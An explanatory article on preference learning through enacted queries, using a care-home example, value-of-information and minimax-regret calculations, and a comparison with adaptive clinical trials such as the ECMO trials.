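# Learning human preferences through interventions that change the world

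## What is a preference query that changes the world?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called a preference learner, estimates what people want from their answers, choices or reactions and acts on the estimate. Developers use it to train chatbots, image generators and robots. The learner usually gets its data by asking people questions, which changes the world very little. But people can judge some changes only after living with them, so the learner has to make such a change before it can learn what they think of it.

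Suppose a care home uses a software assistant to plan its nights, and the assistant has to work out which of two routines the residents prefer. Under routine A, a carer opens every door every two hours and checks on the resident by torchlight. Under routine B, nobody comes in unless a sensor under the mattress detects that the resident has got out of bed.

It can describe both routines and ask each resident to choose. This is a hypothetical query, which asks about an outcome that nobody has brought about. It can show the residents a simulated night under each routine, with the footsteps and the torch under A, and the long quiet and the wait for help after a fall under B. This is a simulated query, in which a simulator produces the outcome and a person (or a model of a person) judges it. Or it can run routine B on one corridor for a week and watch who sleeps, who complains and who asks for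 the old routine back. This is an enacted query, which brings about an outcome in the world and records how people respond.

An enacted query lets someone answer from experience. A resident who has had a torch shone in her face every two hours at night for four years may have no idea how she would sleep without it, so her answer to a description is partly a guess. A week without the checks lets her find out, but nobody looks in on her during that week.

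Published methods mostly use descriptions and simulations. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) uses hypothetical queries about Parkinson's disease. A clinician sees two outcome profiles, each a set of scores on 13 items such as tremor, sleep and hallucinations, and picks the better one for a patient of a given age, sex and disease duration. The clinician does not see which drug led to which profile, and nobody takes a drug as part of the query. The method estimates the drugs' effects from separate patient records.

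Simulated queries go back at least to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) went further and synthesised the behaviour from scratch, so that users could label unsafe behaviour that had never happened.

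*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes something close to an enacted query. In one of its feedback formats, a robot carries out its ordinary plan while a person watches and steps in when an action is unacceptable. The running example is a robot that may break a vase while crossing a room. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback is immediate and accurate, and they tested the method only in simulation. With a real vase and a slow supervisor, the robot would sometimes break the vase before learning that people object.

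### From choices to a reward model

A person prefers A to B if she would rather have A. A learner cannot observe that directly, so it works from behaviour, most often from pairwise comparisons, in which someone sees two options and picks one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people find comparisons easier to give than ratings, though each comparison carries little information. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the practice of training an agent towards goals that it infers from people's judgements.)

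To get from a pile of choices to something an agent can act on, developers fit a reward model, a function that predicts how good people would find an outcome. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score R and sets the probability that a person chooses A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

where e is about 2.718. Say the reward model scores routine A at 2 and routine B at 1. The exponent is then −1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The model expects 73 residents in 100 to choose A. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a gap of three points about 95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would predict exactly the same choices as 2 and 1.

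To fit the model, the developer starts with the answers and looks for the scores that make them most probable. If 73 out of 100 residents pick routine A, the gap between the two routines' scores comes out at about 1. People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random.

The 27 care home residents who chose B may have been careless, or they may really want B. A single set of scores treats both cases as noise around one shared preference. Giordani and colleagues acknowledge this and model one "average clinician". Other researchers fit separate rewards for people who disagree, but a single set of scores remains the default, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) still describes Bradley–Terry as the common choice for the reward models behind language models.

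### Choosing what to ask

In active learning, the learner chooses which question to ask next, to learn a good reward model from as few answers as possible, because each answer takes human effort.

The care home example shows how the choice works. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that residents care mostly about unbroken sleep or mostly about quick help after a fall. A resident picks routine B with probability 0.9 under the sleep hypothesis and 0.1 under the help hypothesis. Her answer therefore moves the assistant from even odds to nine to one in favour of one hypothesis, a gain of about 0.53 bits of information. If the assistant instead asks her to choose between two colours of torch, and both hypotheses give each colour a probability of 0.5, it is just as unable to predict her answer, but the answer gives it no information about which hypothesis is true.

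So the answer to a question can be hard to predict and still teach the learner nothing about its hypotheses. Kaufmann and colleagues raise this objection to methods that pick the question with the least predictable answer. The field has not fully settled which questions are most informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* treats pairs with nearly equal scores as the informative ones, while Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, warn that people give ambiguous answers when two items are almost identical or have nothing in common. Both can be right, since two very different routines may have similar scores.

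In practice, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which those models disagreed most. They admit that this method was crude, and it made performance worse in some tasks. More recent work usually computes the information gain directly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does this for a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a person. The robot first infers from earlier demonstrations what its teacher paid little attention to, such as how close the mug came to the person, and then shows pairs of movements that differ in that respect. In simulation, this method beat standard active learning by up to 30.8 per cent when there were few queries.

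According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), active learning also relies on three assumptions: that preferences are stable and do not depend on the order of the questions, that the learner has chosen a suitable family of models, and that answers are not too noisy. In simulations where preferences broke these assumptions, active learning sometimes did no better than random questions, or did worse.

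All this work treats a question as a demand on some resource, nearly always somebody's time. Christiano and colleagues report that people took three to five seconds on an average query and between half an hour and five hours on a whole task. For Giordani and colleagues, the limit is the clinician time available. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) have a robot ask only when the value of information (the expected improvement in later decisions from an answer) passes a threshold, so that it doesn't bother people too often. Kaufmann and colleagues tabulate six factors that researchers use to select queries, including "query cost", which refers to the time a person may have to wait while the computer generates a good question. Even Anand and Saisubramanian, whose subject is a robot's side effects, define the cost of feedback as the human's time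 or mental effort.

Measuring a query's burden by the person's time is reasonable when the query is a clip on a screen or two columns of symptom scores, because time is most of what such a query requires. The same measure causes trouble when applied to enacted queries. Running routine B for a week takes none of the residents' time, because they go to bed and the assistant reads the sensors. By the standard measure, it is the least demanding of the three queries. It is also very likely the most informative, so a standard active learner would choose it first.

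Kaufmann and colleagues raise a similar problem as a direction for future research. They ask whether an agent should visit situations that may be bad in order to learn the reward function better. In a video game, a bad situation means a low score, and the player can start again.

### What the accounting leaves out

The week on routine B could have effects that the residents' time does not measure. It could harm the residents being queried. A resident who falls without setting off the sensor may lie on the floor until breakfast. It could also harm people whose preferences were not being queried, such as the one carer who must answer every alarm on the corridor, or a neighbour kept awake by the alarms.

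Some of the effects may be irreversible. The assistant can bring routine A back on Monday morning, but it cannot mend a broken hip, and if the home let a night carer go because B needs fewer staff, she may have found other work.

Trying a routine can also change the preference the assistant is trying to learn. A resident who hated the first two nights may have got used to the quiet by Sunday, so the assistant records a liking that the routine produced. One frightening night could push her the other way. Asking about a description can also affect preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that rewording the question shifted the preferences people gave, although the effect was fairly small, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research in which people often construct a preference when asked about it. Still, rewording a question is a much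 smaller intervention than changing how someone sleeps for a week.

Last, the assistant may be using people without their agreement. A night routine applies to everyone on a corridor, including residents who would have refused it and residents with dementia who cannot follow an explanation, and none of them can opt out. Informed consent, the agreement of someone who understands what will happen to them, is therefore harder to get for an enacted query than for a survey question, which any resident can decline by not answering.

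### Why compare it with a clinical trial?

Medical researchers have had to face all of these problems, because they also learn by doing things to people. In a randomised trial, they assign participants to treatments by chance, typically giving one group the new treatment and another a placebo or the usual care, and compare what happens to them. Chance assignment tends to balance the groups, even for differences between patients that nobody has measured. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* explains that researchers traditionally fix the design, carry out the study and analyse the data at the end.

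An adaptive trial is one whose design changes, by rules fixed in advance, as results come in. The rules may allow researchers to enrol more people, drop a treatment, or change the share of participants who get each one. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, a standard for reporting such trials, and the international guideline for drug trials presented in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Bretz, Rantell and Koch) both require this advance planning in their definitions. *Key design considerations for adaptive clinical trials* (Thorlund, Haggstrom and colleagues, 2018) adds that statisticians test the decision rules in simulation before the first participant enrols, and that an adaptive design can limit how many people end up on the worse treatment.

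An adaptive trial uses the results so far to decide how to treat its next patients, which closely resembles the way an active learner uses the answers so far to pick its next question. When the assistant in the care home asks an enacted question, it does nearly the same thing as the trial, because each night on routine B is both a measurement and part of someone's care. But trial designers have also had to ask what the people in the study are owed. For instance, before they assign treatments at random, they look for equipoise, which is real uncertainty or disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. The selection rules in preference learning have no counterpart to this check.

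One limit of the comparison is that a trial usually measures health outcomes, and traditionally bases its verdict on a single primary one, while preference learning aims to find out what people want. The option that does best on the primary outcome may not be the one people want. Giordani and colleagues show this with Parkinson's disease, where dopamine replacement improves movement but can cause hallucinations and problems with impulse control, and patients differ in how they weigh the benefit against the harms. In the care home, a trial might count falls. Routine B could lead to more falls and still be what most residents want, which the trial would miss.

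The other difference is that a trial commonly has an outside body that can stop it. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and in many trials a data monitoring committee reviews interim results and can call for an early end if one group is clearly doing better or worse. Preference learners have no such oversight built in. Myers and colleagues got approval from Stanford's research board before testing their driving simulation with human subjects, but that approval covered only their experiment. The only check on a robot that later used the method would be the threshold in its own code, which they suggest setting at whatever value yields the desired number of queries.

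## When is trying something worth its side effects?

An answer is useful to a preference learner only if it could change what the learner does next. If the care home would keep routine A whatever its residents replied, there would be no point in asking them. Decision theorists therefore calculate the value of information by comparing how well the decision would turn out, on average, if the learner saw the answer first with how well it would turn out if the learner decided now.

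Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, use an example about air pollution. Suppose a government will halve traffic pollution only if this prevents more than 500 strokes a year. Its best estimate is 375, so it does nothing. If research put the true figure at 450, the government would still do nothing and would gain nothing from the research. If the true figure were 700, it would adopt the policy, for a net benefit equal to preventing 200 strokes a year. The value of the research is the average of such gains across all its possible findings, and subtracting the cost of the study gives its net value. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same subtraction to chatbots, which should ask the user a question only if its value exceeds a fixed amount representing the user's time and effort.

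On average, free information cannot hurt a sensible decision-maker, who can always ignore it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for assistants that ask clarifying questions, but only for questions that "change only information" and leave the available actions and their values unchanged. An enacted query breaks that condition. For example, some residents will have spent a week living under routine B by the time the residents have shown what they think of it.

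The net value of an enacted query therefore has three parts:

net value = G + D − C

G is the value of information, or how much the information improves later decisions. D is the direct effect on the people tested, which is positive if the change does them good. C is the cost of running the experiment.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a program, REVOIR, that makes a similar comparison. It can ask the user what a request means, or act on its best guess and learn from the correction. In one test with a small language model, REVOIR needed 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation, while a version that only tried to reduce its uncertainty needed 6.9 for almost the same accuracy. Guessing is sensible in that test because a rejected answer earned nothing and the user only had to give a correction, whereas a bad night routine can do considerable harm.

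### The care home in numbers

Suppose the home has to choose a night routine for the next 100 resident-months, where a resident-month is one resident living there for one month. Routine A scores 0 points per resident-month. Routine B scores either 1 or −1, and the assistant assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Adopting B outright would score 100 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −20 on average, so without more information the home keeps A and scores 0.

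The home could test B for 10 resident-months, and we assume the test reveals whether B is better. If B is better, the home uses it for the other 90 resident-months, so G is 0.4 × 90 = 36. The residents in the test get B whether or not it is better, so D is 10 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −2. Testing is therefore worth 34 − C.

C covers the disruption and risk of changing the routine abruptly, when carers don't yet know the alarms and nobody has adjusted the sensors. A home that introduced B gradually would avoid these problems, so C counts against the test but not against adopting B. C is measured in the same points as everything else, so if C is 5, the disruption is as bad as five resident-months on the worse routine.

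The assistant could instead ask a hypothetical question, which has no side effects and gets the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The chance of a correct yes is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the chance of a mistaken yes is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the home adopts B after a yes and keeps A after a no, asking is worth 100 × (0.32 − 0.12) = 20.

The home could also ask first and test only after a yes. A yes comes up 44 per cent of the time, so the expected loss from testing is 0.44C. A correct yes leads to B for all 100 resident-months, while a mistaken one leads to B for only 10, because the test then reveals the error. The plan is worth 0.32 × 100 − 0.12 × 10 − 0.44C, or 30.8 − 0.44C.

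| Plan | Expected value | C = 2 | C = 10 | C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test at once | 34 − C | 32 | 24 | 4 |
| Ask, then test after a yes | 30.8 − 0.44C | 29.9 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| Ask only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Testing right away is best if C is below about 5.7. Between 5.7 and about 24.5, the home should ask first and then test, and above 24.5 it should only ask.

Both thresholds come from the uncertainty that remains after the answer. After a no, there is still a one-in-seven chance that B is better, so a test would be worth about 5.7 points before subtracting C. If C is lower than that, the home would test even after a no, so it may as well skip the question. After a yes, there is a three-in-eleven chance that B is worse. If it is, a test would save the residents from 90 months of it, so the test is worth 90 × 3/11, or about 24.5, before subtracting C.

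Under "ask only", the home adopts B for everyone after a yes that is wrong three times in eleven, so the plan is less cautious than it sounds. Its value of 20 also assumes that the home would keep B even if it went badly, but carers would notice this during a gradual rollout. If they found out after 50 resident-months and could go back to A, asking would be worth 26 instead of 20, and the upper threshold would drop to about 10.9. A gradual rollout that the home can abandon is a slow enacted query, and it is an alternative to the abrupt one.

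An assistant that looks only one step ahead would miss the middle plan. It would compare 34 − C with 20 and test immediately whenever C was below 14, even though asking first is better once C reaches 5.7. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and Myers and colleagues likewise value each of their robot's questions as if it were the last.

Looking further ahead can take a lot of computing. In *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026) simulated a trial that stops recruiting when further data are no longer worth their cost. Estimating the value of data from the next batch of participants took about five seconds. Allowing for one further batch after that took about three days and, in their example, led to the same decisions.

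The example also fixes the size of the test at 10 resident-months. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, work out the best size for a company that tries two versions of something, such as an email, on some customers and gives the winner to the rest. A larger test picks the winner more reliably, but it gives more people the loser and leaves fewer to benefit. With N customers, the best number to put on each version is

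n = √(N r²/4 + (3r²/4)²) − 3r²/4

where r compares the scatter between individual customers with the uncertainty about each version's average. If r is 2, the company should put about 7 people on each version out of 100 customers, and about 97 on each out of 10,000. The best test grows roughly with the square root of the population, so a large population can learn at the expense of a much smaller share of its members. Feit and Berman point out that statisticians had already studied the same problem for clinical trials, with a limited number of future patients in place of the customers.

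### Why not just ask more people?

Since the question is free, the assistant could ask several residents and follow the majority. If each resident errs independently, the majority of three is right 89.6 per cent of the time and the majority of five 94.2 per cent. A test then has fewer errors to correct, so the upper threshold falls from 24.5 with one answer to about 13.3 with three and 7.6 with five, and it approaches zero as more answers are added. With three answers, testing at once is already never the best option, because a test would not be worthwhile after a majority no even if C were zero.

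But the residents may all be wrong for the same reason. Perhaps the description leaves out the noise of the alarms, so everyone who reads it likes B more than they would after a week of it. If a fault like this causes the whole 20 per cent chance of error, later answers add no information to the first, and the upper threshold stays at 24.5 however many residents the assistant asks. In a milder case, there is a one-in-ten chance that the description misleads everybody, and the remaining errors are random. A thousand answers would remove the random part, but the majority would still be wrong one time in ten, and the threshold would fall to about 12.9.

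The worst case is an assistant that mistakes shared error for random error. After five yeses, it would treat the answers as independent evidence and put the chance that B is better at 99.9 per cent. If all five answers share the same fault, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the chance is still about 73 per cent. The assistant would be too confident and skip a test worth up to 24.5 points.

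Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, warn that questions may give biased results because people find it hard to judge a comparison in the abstract. Experiments would be needed to measure how much hypothetical choices differ from real ones. Laidlaw and Russell study what a learner can infer from decisions people already make under uncertainty. If a doctor treats patients for a heart attack whenever the chance of one is above 20 per cent, she acts as if a missed heart attack is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The care home could similarly look at when its carers check on a resident outside the schedule. This would need no test and would not depend on the wording of a description, although it would reveal the carers' preferences more directly than the residents'.

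### When nobody knows the odds

The calculation so far depends on the 40 per cent chance that B is better. If the assistant has no good basis for that number, it can use minimax regret, a rule that does without probabilities. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it in three steps for an agent that only partly knows a user's reward function:

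1. The regret of a plan under one possible reward function is how far the plan falls short of the best plan for that function.
2. The plan's maximum regret is the largest such shortfall over all the reward functions that fit what the agent knows.
3. The agent chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret.

In the care home, keeping A and adopting B each have a maximum regret of 100, because either could be the worse choice. Testing has a regret of C if B is better and 10 + C if B is worse, so its maximum is 10 + C. If the home can't ask, it should therefore test whenever C is below 90, whereas under the earlier odds it should test only if C is below 34. The threshold is much higher under minimax regret because a 100-point mistake gets full weight, however unlikely it is.

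Under maximin, a rule that protects against the worst outcome, the home would keep A for ever, because A's worst possible score is 0, while a test could end at −10 − C. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret partly because maximin gives such conservative plans.

The same rule can guide the choice of questions. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* describes a system that asks whichever question could reduce its maximum regret most, and stops once that regret is acceptable or the questions become too burdensome.

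*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) and Regan and Boutilier both concentrate on questions that could change the plan. In simulated problems with 50 unknown rewards, Regan and Boutilier's program found the best plan after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, although about two-thirds of its original uncertainty about the rewards remained.

Because those questions were hypothetical, the program could ask about any situation without visiting it and never had to choose between exploring and doing well. With an enacted query, the agent does face that choice and has to weigh a fall in maximum regret against C. *UCP-Networks* (2013), which also uses minimax regret to choose questions, concedes that comparing a worst-case improvement with the burden of a query is open to doubt. The comparison is doubtful in the care home because the threshold of 90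 balances a burden that the residents will certainly bear against a loss that may have almost no chance of happening.

Answers can also be wrong, a difficulty that Regan and Boutilier leave to future work. A yes that might be wrong does not rule out either possibility, so it cannot reduce the maximum regret. But if the assistant knows that the answer is right 80 per cent of the time, it can average over the possible answers. Following the answer then has an expected regret of 20 whichever routine is better, and testing immediately is better only if C is below 10.

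### Putting harm and information on one scale

Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but it still requires scoring the outcomes. Jackson and colleagues say the decision-maker must be willing to convert every relevant outcome into a single measure, or into two that can be traded off directly. Health economists trade off health against money by setting a willingness to pay. NICE, the British body that assesses treatments, uses about £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of life in full health.

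The dollar value placed on a health benefit can decide which treatment is the better choice. Dymock and colleagues compare two ways of protecting babies from a respiratory virus: vaccinating the mother, which costs 330 Australian dollars, and immunising the baby, which costs 590. They value each avoided medical visit at 5,200 dollars. In one of their scenarios, 12 per cent of babies need a visit if the mother is vaccinated and 10 per cent if the baby is immunised, and vaccinating the mother is the better choice. With the same visit rates, immunising the baby would be the better choice if an avoided visit were worth more than 13,000 dollars.

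Somebody in the care home has to decide C, the number of months of better sleep that would make up for one frightening night. Two sensible nurses might set C at 3 and 15, and they would then choose different plans even if they agreed on all the facts. Irreversible losses, such as a death, are even harder to measure on this scale.

### Who estimates the cost?

The assistant would normally estimate C itself. Suppose a broken hip counts as 200 points and nothing else about the test matters. If the abrupt change adds a 1 per cent chance of a broken hip, C is 2 and the home should test at once. At 5 per cent, C is 10 and the home should ask first. At 15 per cent, C is 30 and it should only ask. The assistant has little evidence about which of these probabilities is right, because nobody at the home has lived under routine B.

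Published systems mostly avoid the problem by taking the cost as given. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the agent knows the cost function. In their question-answering experiments, the cost is the number of words over a limit set by the user. Dong and colleagues also supply the cost, but the language model estimates the benefit, and that estimate can be wrong even when the cost is known. The models' stated probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well when they guessed animals and less well when they diagnosed illnesses. In a game that mixed the two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, beat every tuned alternative when the cost of asking was low. At the highest cost it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. It seems to have overestimated the benefit of its questions.

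In the care home, underestimating C can lose far more points than overestimating it. If the assistant's estimate is too high, it may only ask when it should have tested, which loses at most 14 points (34 − 20). There is no such limit on the loss when the estimate is too low. For example, if the assistant tests at once because it believes C is 2, and C is really 100, the plan is worth −66. This is a good reason to use a high estimate of C, and to get it from someone who does not depend on the assistant's own model, such as the nurse in charge of the corridor.

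### Who bears the harm?

Even if the total is correct, the harm may be distributed unfairly. If C is 5, the formula gives the same answer whether the disruption harms ten residents by half a point each or harms only one resident, who panics when nobody comes, by all 5 points.

The problem grows with the number of people who stand to benefit. Suppose a chain of homes will apply the result to 10,000 resident-months instead of 100, but still tests B for only 10. The threshold for immediate testing rises from 5.7 to 1,420, and the upper threshold from 24.5 to about 2,725. They rise because more people elsewhere stand to gain, and their gains can outweigh more harm to the residents in the test, who are no better able to bear it than before.

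A medical example shows how much harm to participants this kind of calculation could allow. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* estimates the value of a further trial of a scheme for checking penicillin allergies. About 80,000 patients would be eligible for the scheme over ten years. The best trial would enrol 840 people and cost £1.85 million, and its expected net value would be £241.7 million, or about £288,000 per participant. Although nobody proposes such a trial, the calculation would still favour one that took roughly ten years of healthy life from every participant, valued at NICE's rates.

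A rule against acting without consent has to come from outside the weighing of benefits against side effects. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for software that offers help without being asked, weighs the value of a question against its burden but keeps consent in a separate record. Only a verified act of giving or withdrawing consent can change that record, however large the expected benefit.

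## How do adaptive trials balance learning against participants' welfare?

A test of fixed size continues even if the early results are bad. If the care home sets aside ten resident-months for routine B, the last resident to try it gets B even if the first nine slept terribly. In 1933 William Thompson proposed a way to act on early results while still collecting more. Each new patient is given a treatment with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the results so far. Statisticians now call this Thompson sampling, and *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces the field back to it.

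Suppose doctors know nothing about treatments A and B, and for each one they consider every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first patient gets A and recovers. The second gets B and does not. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of A's success rate a is now 2a, and the probability that B's rate lies below a is 2a − a². The probability that A is better is therefore

∫₀¹ 2a(2a − a²) da = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

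and the third patient gets A with probability 5/6. B keeps a one-in-six chance because a single failure may be bad luck. If B goes on failing, its chance shrinks towards zero.

In 1969 the statistician Marvin Zelen took up a simpler rule, play-the-winner. After a success, the next patient gets the same treatment, and after a failure, the next patient gets the other one. This needs no calculation, but a doctor who knows the last result also knows what the next patient will get, and could choose whom to enrol on that basis. In 1978 Wei and Durham made the assignment random again by using an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The doctor draws a ball, gives that treatment and puts the ball back. If the treatment succeeds, the doctor adds another ball for it, and if it fails, the doctor adds one for the other treatment.

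All of these are early forms of response-adaptive randomisation, which shifts the odds of assignment towards the treatment that is doing better so far. (Zelen's rule shifts them all the way.)

### The ECMO trials

*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes the urn's first clinical use, in a trial at the University of Michigan. The patients were newborns with failing lungs who, by the entry criteria, had at least an 80 per cent chance of dying. Conventional care meant a ventilator and drugs. The alternative was ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), in which a modified heart-lung machine adds oxygen to the baby's blood outside the body, usually for several days, while the lungs rest. In an earlier series, 28 of 40 dying babies who weighed over two kilograms had survived on ECMO.

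The doctors felt obliged to run a randomised trial but were "reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment" from every second baby, and the urn was their compromise. It suited the disease too, since they usually knew within days whether a baby would live. They asked parents for consent only after the draw, and only for ECMO. The first four draws went like this:

| Baby | Chance of ECMO | Ball drawn | Result | Urn afterwards (ECMO : conventional) |
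|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | ECMO | Lived | 2 : 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | Conventional | Died | 3 : 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | ECMO | Lived | 4 : 1 |
| 4 | 4/5 | ECMO | Lived | 5 : 1 |

The second baby's death added an ECMO ball, just as a survival on ECMO would have. By the tenth baby, the chance of ECMO had reached 10/11. The random draw then stopped under a rule set in advance, and two more babies got ECMO directly. All 11 babies on ECMO survived to leave hospital, and the one on conventional care died. Three of the 11 died later, one of them after having a brain haemorrhage while on ECMO.

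Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the study proved ECMO's benefit. Many doctors were unconvinced, because only one baby had received conventional care for comparison. If ECMO made no difference, the second baby would have died and the other nine would have lived on either treatment. In that case, the urn would still have assigned only the second baby to conventional care about one time in 22 (1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × ... × 10/11). The result suggests that ECMO helped, but it is weak evidence for an invasive treatment.

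The rest of the evidence for ECMO came from past patients. Bartlett and colleagues calculated a probability of 1.0 that ECMO was better, but they assumed that 90 per cent of such babies die on conventional care, which their trial had tested on only one baby. They acknowledge that the conclusion depends on having picked babies who were that ill, and say they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Given the outcomes of the first two babies, starting with one pair meant a 27 per cent chance that the next eight would all draw ECMO, as long as each lived. Starting with three pairs would have reduced that chance to 8 per cent.

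Doctors at Harvard reviewed the evidence in 1985 and decided that it did not justify routine use of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). But in 1982 and 1983, 11 of the 13 babies given conventional care at two Harvard hospitals for severe persistent pulmonary hypertension, a condition in which too little oxygen reaches the blood, had died. The doctors therefore designed a trial in two stages. In the first, they randomised babies until a set number had died in either group. In the second, every baby got the treatment given to the other group. All 9 babies on ECMO in the first stage lived, and 4 of the 10 on conventional care died. In the second stage, 19 of 20 babies lived on ECMO. The difference in survival was statistically significant, and the lower 95 per cent confidence limit for ECMO's advantage was 13 percentage points.

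Critics argued that the trial should never have taken place, because the doctors already had good reason to think ECMO better, and four of the ten babies given conventional care died. The other six survived. If 85 per cent of babies on conventional care had still been dying, the chance of six or more out of ten surviving would have been about one in 700. The old death rate was evidently a poor guide to these babies, perhaps because care had improved or because the earlier ones were sicker. The Michigan doctors had relied on a similar rate, so the Harvard trial weakened their argument for ECMO even though it supported their conclusion. The critics are still right that a doctor who read the hospital's records in 1985 would have expected the conventional group to do much worse than it did, and the trial went ahead on that expectation.

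The controversy discouraged researchers from using the method. In *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025) found 65 trials planned with response-adaptive randomisation up to October 2023. The first was the Michigan trial, and the next on their list date from 2003. The list seems to omit a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, described by Robertson and colleagues, that also used the urn. That trial began with a burn-in, a period of fixed odds that guarantees some patients in each group. Of the trials that Wilson and colleagues found, 88 per cent also have one.

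### What do shifting odds cost?

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real difference between treatments. Unequal groups usually reduce it, because the smaller group's average is imprecise. If outcomes vary equally on both treatments, 100 patients split 90 to 10 give only as precise a comparison as 36 patients split evenly. Shifting the odds of assignment during a trial also adds noise, because luck among the early patients affects which treatments later patients get. In *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, London (2018) defends shifting the odds on ethical grounds but accepts the apparent consensus that, with two treatments, it is less efficient than fixed, equal odds.

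Robertson and colleagues reply that this depends on the method. Statisticians have worked out which split gives the fewest expected failures for a given power. If the success rates are p₀ and p₁, the share of patients on treatment 1 should be

√p₁ / (√p₀ + √p₁)

In simulations, designs that aimed at this split had as much power as assigning patients by coin toss, or slightly more. But with success rates of 25 and 35 per cent, the split puts only 54 per cent of patients on the better treatment. A different split, the one with the most power, can put most patients on the worse treatment. With success rates of 70 and 90 per cent, only 40 per cent of patients get the better one.

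Shifting odds can also go the wrong way. The statistician Peter Thall and colleagues simulated trials of up to 200 patients and found that Thompson sampling had up to a 43 per cent chance of putting over 20 more patients on the worse treatment than on the better one. Robertson and colleagues ran their own comparison, with 10,000 simulated trials of 200 patients for each method and success rates of 25 and 35 per cent:

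| Method | Average surplus of patients on the better treatment | Chance of a surplus over 20 on the worse | Average successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Urn | 14 | 1.1% | 61 |
| Power-preserving split | 17 | 0.3% | 61 |
| Tempered Thompson sampling | 50 | 3.8% | 63 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Always the better treatment | 200 | 0% | 70 |

The tempered version raises Thompson's odds to a power that grows from almost 0 at the start of the trial to 1/2 at the end. Early patients are therefore assigned almost by coin toss. For the last patient, odds of 5 to 1 become √5 to 1, which is about a 69 per cent chance of getting the favoured treatment.

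The fair baseline for the criticism is a coin toss, which assigned over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one in 7 per cent of trials. Thompson sampling did so twice as often, and its imbalances were much larger. In the unluckiest 2.5 per cent of its trials, at least 191 of the 200 patients got the worse treatment. It still averaged five more successes than the coin toss, while the urn averaged one more. So a researcher who wants almost no risk of favouring the worse treatment has to give up most of the benefit to patients, at least when the two treatments are this close.

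The conflict between learning and welfare eases when the treatments differ more. Once the better treatment succeeds more than about 40 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for the worse one, the coin toss is more likely than any of the adaptive methods to produce a large surplus of patients on the worse treatment. Larger trials also ease the conflict. In trials of 654 patients with the original success rates, Thompson sampling's chance of a comparable surplus, more than a tenth of the patients, fell to 4.2 per cent, and it averaged 220 successes against the coin toss's 196.

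The results of real trials look better than those of the simulations, but they are hard to interpret. Among trials with results, Wilson and colleagues found none that gave too many patients an ineffective treatment, and on average the trials needed 22 per cent fewer participants than planned. But over half of them did not adequately report how the odds of receiving each treatment changed. Most of the 65 trials also planned other adaptations, such as ending early, which may account for much of the reduction in participants.

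Patients can also change while a trial is running. If later patients are healthier and the trial is by then assigning more patients to treatment A, A gets more of the healthy patients and looks better than it is. Robertson and colleagues cite a simulation in which two equally good treatments were given to 100 patients in groups of ten, and the test should have produced a false positive 5 per cent of the time. When the success rate rose by 24 percentage points during the trial, the false positive rate under a variant of Thompson sampling was almost 15 per cent, up from 9 per cent without drift. Under a method that puts patients' benefit first, it rose from 5 per cent to almost 25. Under the power-preserving split, it stayed just above 5.

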